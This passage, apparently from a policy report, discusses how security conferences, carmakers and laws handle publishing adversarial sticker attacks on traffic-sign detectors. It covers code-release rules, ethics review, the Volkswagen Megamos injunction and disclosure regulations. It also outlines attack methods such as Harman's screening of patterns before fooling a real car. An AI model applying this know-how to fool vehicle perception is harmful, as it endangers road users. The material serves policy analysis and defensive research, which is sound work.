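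USENIX Security enforces its submission policies. The chairs of the 2025 conference, quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025), rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for violations. Most of these rejections came in the first round. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026), a study of ethics rules at the four leading conferences, reports that the rejection rate for that round exceeded 20% and that the main cause was missing ethics sections. A weak reason for withholding code is much harder to spot than a missing section, because the reviewer has to know what an attacker could do with the code.

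Few papers seem to release nothing. Doupé uses an acceptance rate of 17% for USENIX Security, which would give about 405 accepted papers in 2025. The statistics page *USENIX Security* reports 394 papers with an availability badge that year, or roughly 97%. Because the 17% is rounded, the actual number of accepted papers could be anywhere from 394 to 417, so the share without a badge is between zero and about 6%.

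This estimate does not measure how often authors withhold attack code. USENIX Security's *Badges* defines the availability badge by the artifacts that authors describe in their Open Science section, so authors who publish their data but keep their attack program private can still earn it. To measure how often authors use the exemption, someone would have to read the appendices and count the withheld files.

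The same statistics give an idea of what the rule achieved.

| Conference | Available | Functional | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2024, voluntary | 142 | 126 (89%) | 99 (70%) |
| USENIX Security 2025, sharing by default | 394 | 204 (52%) | 150 (38%) |
| IEEE S&P 2026, voluntary | 56 | 46 (82%) | 37 (66%) |

The figures for IEEE S&P come from *Results*, the conference's list of evaluated artifacts. When sharing is voluntary, few authors share their code, and most of those who do also want it tested. The USENIX rule led many others to share but do only the minimum, so the proportion of shared code that was tested fell sharply. The number of papers with reproduced results still rose by about half. However, for 190 of the 394 papers from 2025, the badge confirms only that the files are available, and the studies of old repositories found that much research code does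 not run.

### The other security conferences

ACM CCS has the requirements closest to those of USENIX. Its template for 2026 papers includes an Open Science appendix, where authors must justify anything they do not share. Acceptable reasons include "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely" and responsible disclosure. The organisers encourage authors who withhold material to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts so that reviewers can still assess the method. They also allow authors to give reviewers login details instead of an open link, which would suit a printable pattern better.

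The word "prematurely" implies that the release comes later, as in the USENIX rule of 2026. Neither conference required a date.

IEEE S&P strongly encouraged authors to share code for accepted 2026 papers, and NDSS does the same for 2027. At both conferences, researchers who study attacks can keep their code private without claiming an exemption. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS, a smaller conference, also has an Open Science appendix, but authors only need to state that they have "valid reasons" for leaving artifacts out.

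| Conference | Code | Ethics section | Who examines ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Required, or an explanation | Strongly encouraged | Reviewers and an ethics committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required, or a justification | Required if the paper raises concerns | Reviewers and the chairs of each subject area |
| NDSS 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Optional | Reviewers and an ethics board |
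| IEEE S&P 2026 | Strongly encouraged | Not required of every paper | Reviewers and an ethics committee |

These differences let authors choose a conference by its rules on code. If Alder's group expects USENIX reviewers to demand the attack code, it can send the paper to NDSS instead and not mention code release. A strict rule at one conference may therefore lead some authors to submit attack papers elsewhere and still keep their code private.

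### Vision and machine-learning conferences

Much of the work on sign recognition appears at computer-vision and machine-learning conferences. These conferences, including CVPR, ICCV, ICML and NeurIPS, have encouraged authors to submit code without making it a general condition of acceptance. NeurIPS authors also fill in a checklist. In the 2025 version, they could answer "no" to the question about code and explain why, and reviewers could not reject a paper for that alone unless the code was central to its contribution. Another item concerned safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse.

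These conferences have weaker rules, but in the survey by Shen and colleagues, their driving-security papers came with code more often than those from security conferences. Hardware explained only part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably habit, because machine-learning researchers expect to compare a new method with older ones on the same test, and a method without code is easy to leave out.

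Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. The researchers answered in 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It does suggest that support for open code coexisted with support for some prior review even then.

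### How ethics committees handle attack papers

Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. Half of the researchers were senior, and most of those had chaired a conference or an ethics committee. The interviews cannot show how common an opinion is, but they give a good account of how the committees work.

A committee normally sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. One or two members then read it and question the authors through the submission system. They can recommend rejection, but the conference chairs decide. In 2025, USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members, which interviewees described as effective.

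This procedure depends on reviewers recognising a danger, and interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethical problems. A reviewer who knows detectors well may spend all the available time on the loss function without asking which car the pattern worked against. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of unflagged papers. It might be simpler to flag every attack paper that reports success against a product on sale.

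If a paper describes an attack on a commercial car, the committee is likely to ask whether the authors told the maker. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX expected researchers to report a flaw as soon as they found it, and reviewers could reject a paper whose authors had neither done so before submission nor argued convincingly for a delay. If a flaw affected many organisations, USENIX suggested reporting it through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That would make sense for a pattern that fools cars from six makers.

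Interviewees agreed that disclosure is crucial, but some wanted to allow exceptions, such as for companies that had broken embargoes or hardware makers with long development cycles. Carmakers also have long development cycles. Interviewees said that authors can often fix a missing disclosure by writing to the company during the review. Alder would still do better to write earlier, because a committee that first hears of a vulnerable car in April has little time before the paper is final.

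Conference committees do not always agree. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Two others were not concerned about rejected papers appearing at lesser venues, where one said they have "basically no impact". That may be true of academic careers, but a pattern that hides stop signs works equally well if it is published at an obscure workshop or on a preprint server, so rejecting the paper does little to keep the pattern from an attacker. A committee can reduce that harm more by persuading the authors to remove the car's name or close the archive, which requires keeping the authors in the discussion.

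Hantke and colleagues recommend an ethics section for every paper, with clearly defined exceptions. USENIX will not require one for every paper in 2027. There are reasonable arguments for this decision, since two junior interviewees mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission and can ask for more information.

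Making the appendix voluntary could still matter for attack research. One interviewee observed that the worst problems tend to come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to their work. A group that tests stickers on a rented car may see the test as an experiment on a machine. When the appendix was compulsory, such a group had to consider the car's owners at least once before submitting. Those who write a voluntary one will mostly be authors who have already thought about the owners.

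### Whether the exemption undoes the rule

Almost every attack paper involves some adversarial risk, so the 2027 exemption, read literally, could cover the code for RP2 as easily as a print that fools a car currently on sale. Authors also have reasons unrelated to safety for claiming the exemption, since cleaning up code takes time and a group may want to keep its program for the next paper. Readers cannot easily tell whether code was withheld for these reasons or out of caution.

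The exemption would weaken the rule most where outside checks are already hard. If researchers can now withhold code for attacks like RP2, SIB and FTE by citing "adversarial risk" without further explanation, the next group to test such attacks will again have to rebuild them.

Reviewers who have the attack program can catch some problems before publication, such as a missing setting or an error in the counting script. USENIX's confidentiality rules make it safer for authors to share the program with them. For a paper that presents only an attack, this confidential check may be enough for a year or two.

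A committee's check of the code is not enough for a paper that proposes a defence. A committee that ran Sabre's code, with its faulty line, would have seen the defence appear to work. Outsiders need the defence's code, and often the original attack code, to test the paper's claims with new attacks, so reviewers should be much less willing to exempt either from release.

The rule can still be effective with a broad exemption if reviewers insist on a specific reason for each file withheld. "The code could be misused" should not be enough, because it applies equally to a program that gives an attacker nothing beyond the paper. A useful justification would name the file, explain what it adds for an attacker who has already read the paper, and give a date or an event after which the authors will release it. For 2027, USENIX does not require a date or event, but reviewers can still ask for one.

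Alder has tested the pattern only on a research detector, so withholding the code would be hard to justify, and reviewers should ask for it. If the pattern hid the sign from a popular car on all ten drives, Alder could reasonably withhold the print and its exact settings for a limited time. The group would give both to the reviewers, submit the program for the optional tests, and publish the weights, the counting script and the parts of the video that do not reveal the pattern.

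## Company practice and legal limits

A conference can accept Alder's paper and excuse the group from releasing its code, but the carmaker decides how much of the car's own software anyone can examine. A company can also ask a court to stop publication, as Volkswagen did in 2013.

### Closed and open driving software

Most carmakers and suppliers publish no driving software that a researcher could run. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) lists Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Mobileye and Tesla among the companies whose source code outsiders cannot analyse. Reviewers get process documents, assessment reports and driving statistics instead. To test such a company's sign reader, a researcher normally has to drive the finished car past a sign and watch the dashboard.

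Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware are open-source systems that cover everything from sensing to control. The company comma.ai publishes openpilot, a driver-assistance program that people install in ordinary cars. In January 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a ten-billion-parameter model that turns camera video into a planned path and a written explanation. Nvidia intends carmakers to use it as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car.

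| Software | What is public | What a researcher can check | What an attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems | The finished car and its manual | Whether the car reacts to a given sign | Patterns from other models, in the hope that they transfer |
| Apollo and Autoware | Code for the whole system, with trained perception models | How a detector's error passes through tracking and planning | Patterns against the published detectors |
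| openpilot | Code and the driving model's weights, but not most of the training data | How the model responds to any video | A gradient from the camera image to the planned path |
| Alpamayo 1 | Weights, code for running the model, a simulator and driving data | The model's path and explanation for any scene | Patterns that might transfer to smaller models trained from it |

These projects are less useful for studying signs than for studying driving in general. Apollo and Autoware normally take the positions of stop signs from a detailed map, so a sticker that fools a camera may not affect them. In its experimental mode, openpilot stops at signs it sees, but it has no separate sign detector, so Alder could not count the frames in which a detector missed a sign.

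An open model helps an attacker most when cars on the road use it. Cars already use openpilot, which the Dirty Road Patch targeted. Alpamayo could help attackers in the same way if smaller models derived from it reproduce its mistakes as well as its skills. Researchers could test whether they do.

Open code also lets outsiders look for ordinary programming errors. Haque and colleagues give the example of a steering program that receives "not a number", the value a computer produces for an undefined result. The program checks whether the steering value is above the maximum or below the minimum. Both comparisons are false for "not a number", so the value passes the checks and reaches the steering.

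They tested whether language models could find errors like this in Autoware, using 46 places in the code that its developers had since fixed. The models found up to 76% of them. Three standard code checkers found none, and a fourth found one while raising 1,301 alerts.

In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) also ran one of the three, CodeQL, on Apollo, Autoware and the simulator AirSim. Its alerts clustered in the perception modules, and many of the flagged weaknesses lasted more than six months. Given how CodeQL did on the 46 known errors, I would not rely on its alerts to show which faults matter most. A code checker also can't find a model's weakness to sticker attacks, which lies in the trained weights.

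Researchers still need a car to see how open software behaves on the road. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared project that runs Apollo on Hongqi electric cars donated by Baidu. Each test record includes the car's state, the software version, the configuration and the scenario, so another team can replay the run. Some of the researchers work for Baidu or the carmaker Geely, and the results are preliminary. Still, the project gives universities a real car whose software they can inspect, which Wang and colleagues did not have.

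### What Harman published about its car tests

Companies also carry out attacks themselves. Nir Morgulis and three colleagues at Harman International, which supplies electronics to carmakers, wrote *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They initially expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to transfer to the car's closed sign reader. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked would have been slow and expensive, so they first screened the patterns on a television.

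The team used its own classifier to compute about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, displayed them on a screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. It then ran a second classifier on the photographs. Each sign's score was the share of camera positions from which this second classifier misclassified the sign, counting only positions from which it classified the unaltered version correctly. About 100 signs scored above 0.9, and the team chose some of these to print.

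The team drove a car past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the signs fooled the reader, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The team counted an attack as a failure if the car showed no reaction to the sign, even though a hiding attack is meant to prevent a reaction. Some signs unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute, which the team counted as a success.

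Screening explains how a 40% success rate is possible when few patterns transfer. Suppose 5% of the 1,500 signs would fool the car, and the television test passes 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It would pass 45 signs that would fool the car and about 71 that would not, so 39% of the signs that passed would work. These pass rates are invented, but the example shows that the 40% applies to screened signs. An attacker can screen signs in the same way and needs only one that works.

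The paper gives the formulas, typical values for the main settings and pictures of six signs. It doesn't name the car, and the team did not publish its program, trained weights or printable files with it. The team had extended the method from *Rogue Signs*, and the code for DARTS, that paper's longer successor, is public. Readers could use that code to rebuild the team's method, but they could not check the 40% figure. Independent checks are more valuable here because Harman's security unit had a commercial interest in showing that the danger was real.

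Also in 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab published an investigation of a Tesla. The lab started the wipers by showing the car an image of noise, and reported that stickers on the road could create a false lane. Tesla replied that it had already fixed the main software vulnerability in the report. It did not consider the altered surroundings a realistic concern, because the driver could take over at any time. Tesla therefore treated a break-in, but not a fooled camera, as a vulnerability. Most of the relevant laws leave it unclear whether a fooled camera counts as one.

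### Attack toolkits

Anyone can also download general attack software. IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020. Volunteers and company employees have continued to maintain it. Researchers at Google and elsewhere started CleverHans, which Nicolas Papernot's laboratory at the University of Toronto now maintains, but its last major version came out in 2021. Foolbox came from the University of Tübingen, and its original developers and other volunteers have maintained it since.

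DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for similar software through GARD, a programme on defending AI against deception that ran from 2020 to 2024. Two Six Technologies built Armory and has kept it on GitHub. Armory runs attacks and defences under the same conditions so that people can compare them. The research organisation MITRE contributed APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns in public places. DARPA made these materials public so that outside researchers could test their defences with them.

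A general toolkit can search for a harmful change but contains nothing specific to a particular car. To attack a sign reader with ART, Alder would have to connect a detector, restrict the change to part of the sign, choose the distances and lighting to simulate, and account for the printer. An attack tuned to one product already includes those choices, and perhaps the results of road tests, so it would save an attacker much more time.

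The difference has shrunk because ART now includes versions of two attacks made for signs, ShapeShifter and GRAPHITE. If Alder's method is only a new setting for one of them, releasing it gives attackers little that they can't already get.

### Volkswagen's injunction

The best-known court case about publishing a car's weaknesses concerned immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting unless they recognise a chip in the key. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) worked out the secret algorithm in one widely used chip by studying Tango Programmer, a commercial product for making car keys. Their paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, describes three practical ways to recover a key's secret code.

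According to Communications of the ACM (2013), Thales designed the algorithm, EM Microelectronic built it into a chip, and Delphi put the chip into immobilisers for Volkswagen and other carmakers. The researchers told EM about their findings in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Volkswagen could sue in England because one of the researchers, Garcia, had moved to the University of Birmingham, and on 25 June the High Court temporarily banned publication of the key sections.

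Volkswagen's claim was about confidential information, so the company did not have to show that the paper contained a mistake. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, an earlier English ruling had allowed people to reverse-engineer a product they had bought, but the judge in this case thought Tango's maker had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and the researchers should have realised this. He recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

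A reader's comment under Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013) quotes more of the judge's reasoning. He said he would have refused the order if its purpose had been to spare Volkswagen embarrassment, and that a redacted paper could still report that an attack existed. The researchers had refused to remove even one definition. Ed Felten, the article's author, replied that Volkswagen did seem to want to avoid embarrassment, whatever the judge's motives.

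Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson criticised the ruling in an article quoted by barnoldlaw (2013). They argue that the judge misunderstood "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure, because he overlooked that researchers set a publication date at the start. The usual wait for hardware was six months, and this group had allowed nine. They also point out that others could extract the algorithm from the chip without permission for about €50,000.

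By contrast, a Dutch judge in 2008 let researchers from the same university in Nijmegen publish flaws in the Mifare Classic travel card, partly because they had dealt carefully with the card's maker.

After the injunction, Verdult and colleagues withdrew the paper and posted only a hash of it, a string of characters computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, but anyone with the original file can recompute it and confirm that the researchers had written the paper by 2013. The paper appeared in August 2015. By then, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015), the two sides had agreed to remove one sentence about part of the chip's calculations.

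The delay also kept car owners from learning how to prevent one of the three attacks. That attack relied on keys whose memory anyone could overwrite, and an owner with a suitable reader could prevent it by changing a few bits. The researchers could have published this advice in a redacted paper in 2013, so they share some responsibility for the delay.

A similar claim against Alder would be harder to win. The group computed its pattern on a public detector and learned only what any driver could see on the dashboard. The risk would be greater if Alder had signed a confidentiality agreement or copied the model from the car's memory. Since the Volkswagen ruling, a 2016 EU directive has made it lawful in principle to learn a trade secret by testing or taking apart a product one lawfully possesses, and Britain adopted matching rules in 2018. I know of no court that has applied these rules to an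 attack on a perception model.

### China's rules on vulnerabilities

China goes further and directly restricts the publication of vulnerabilities. Digital Policy Alert lists its rules on flaws in "network products" as in force since 1 September 2021. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), researchers may not publish a flaw before the provider has taken steps to fix it, unless they assess it jointly with the provider and report it to the authorities, who then handle publication. They must also publish protective measures along with the flaw. Fines can reach 100,000 yuan.

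It is unclear whether these rules apply to a sign detector. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes vulnerabilities as "weaknesses or flaws" in software, hardware or organisational processes, which could include a model that misreads signs. The Atlantic Council describes them as flaws in code that attackers can exploit, which fits trained weights less well. The car or its camera would also have to count as a network product. I found no case of the authorities applying the rules to a sticker designed to fool a sign detector.

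If the rules apply, they would cause particular trouble for a group like Alder's with a member in China. A carmaker can retrain a detector without removing the weakness, so the group might not know when the product counts as fixed. The rules also prohibit researchers from giving undisclosed details to people abroad, except the product's provider. A strict reading could prevent the group from sending its paper to USENIX's confidential reviewers or sharing the attack with a colleague in another country.

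According to Duan and Xie, China's rule on attack code bans publishing programs made "specifically" for harmful use, so Alder could argue that its program is allowed because it also tests defences. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes a ban on publishing programs that exploit vulnerabilities and put networks at risk, without mentioning "specifically", which would leave Alder less room for that argument. The group should ask a lawyer to check the wording of the Chinese text before releasing anything.

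Chinese providers must pass reports of flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability reporting, told The Record that a government database of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for thieves. Information about a flaw that takes years to fix would be at risk for that whole time.

### American copyright and export rules

In the United States, copyright law bans people from bypassing digital locks on software, even in a car they own. Since 2016, an exemption has allowed this for good-faith security research on vehicles. The Library of Congress reviews such exemptions every three years and last renewed this one in October 2024. Researchers must obtain the vehicle lawfully, test it in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

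A group that drives an unmodified car past a sticker does not need the exemption, because it does not bypass a lock. Copying the detector out of the camera unit probably would require it. The exemption covers "computer programs", and the research must address a "security flaw or vulnerability". It is unsettled whether a file of trained weights is a program and whether a tendency to misread stickers counts as such a flaw.

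Even then, the exemption covers only bypassing the lock. Researchers could still break other laws, such as those on computer misuse, and could infringe copyright by posting the company's software. The law also bans distributing tools made for breaking such locks, but that ban should not affect Alder's code, which only makes patterns for signs.

US export rules restrict public releases less than private ones. Software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely normally counts as "published" and falls outside the controls. The exceptions are mainly for some encryption software, which code for attacking sign recognition would rarely contain. The rules also control certain tools for hacking into computers, defined by what the software does to a device, such as changing how its programs run so that it follows outside commands. A sticker on a traffic sign does not change how a device's programs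 run in this way.

A restricted archive does not count as published, because its users are not allowed to pass the files on. If Alder's group is in the United States and sends a working print to a laboratory abroad, the group may therefore have to check who is receiving it and where. Most sign-attack software would probably need no licence for most countries, but sanctions and restrictions on particular organisations would still apply. Universities usually have an export office that can do this check, and Alder should consult it before promising access to researchers worldwide.

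### The UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It applies to carmakers and does not regulate what researchers publish. In the EU, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States has not adopted it.

To get a vehicle approved, the manufacturer must show that it can identify security risks, monitor new threats and respond to them. It must report on this monitoring to the authorities at least once a year. If the regulation covers sticker attacks, the manufacturer would have to assess whether a published attack affects its vehicles, without waiting for complaints.

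It is debatable whether R155 covers stickers on traffic signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from cyber threats to their electrical or electronic components, and a sticker never touches the car. But its example threats include manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, and a sticker manipulates what a camera collects in a fairly similar way. The EU's separate rules on speed assistance mention manipulated signs as a source of confusion and still leave the driver responsible, so regulators could also treat a misread sign as a known limitation rather than a security flaw.

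This gives researchers a reason to write to the approval authority as well as the carmaker. An official answer on whether R155 covers such an attack would help every later research group, even if the first carmaker takes no action.

### The case for secrecy and the case for checks

Carmakers have a better safety argument for secrecy than Volkswagen had. Cryptographers generally expect a system to stay secure when everyone knows the algorithm, because each user has a secret key that can be changed. A sign detector has no such key, so anyone with its weights can compute an attack directly. That attack may work on every car with the same software until the maker replaces the software.

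Companies also worry about liability and trade secrets. After a crash, a lawyer could use a published test as evidence that the maker knew about a weakness. Ignoring a reported weakness would carry a similar risk, so liability is a better argument against careless publication than against testing. Keeping model weights secret also has commercial value, since a supplier such as Mobileye has spent years collecting data and sells its systems to competing carmakers.

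Researchers answer that nobody outside the company can properly check a closed system. Wang and colleagues found one car that two old attacks fooled every time, but could not find out why. Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. Harman fooled a production car without access to its model, and the Megamos algorithm was officially secret even though a €1,000 product for making keys contained it.

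A carmaker could allow better checks without publishing its model by letting an independent laboratory feed altered road videos directly into the sign reader. The laboratory could then publish the share of approaches on which each software version missed the sign. Testing this way would not require a moving car, which the Harman team needed because its car's sign reader worked only while the car was moving.

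The carmaker would have to limit who could use such a test mode, since an attacker could run thousands of patterns through it in an afternoon. The laboratory would need the right to publish unfavorable results without the carmaker's approval. Regulators could require both conditions as part of approving a new car, which would spare researchers from negotiating with each company.
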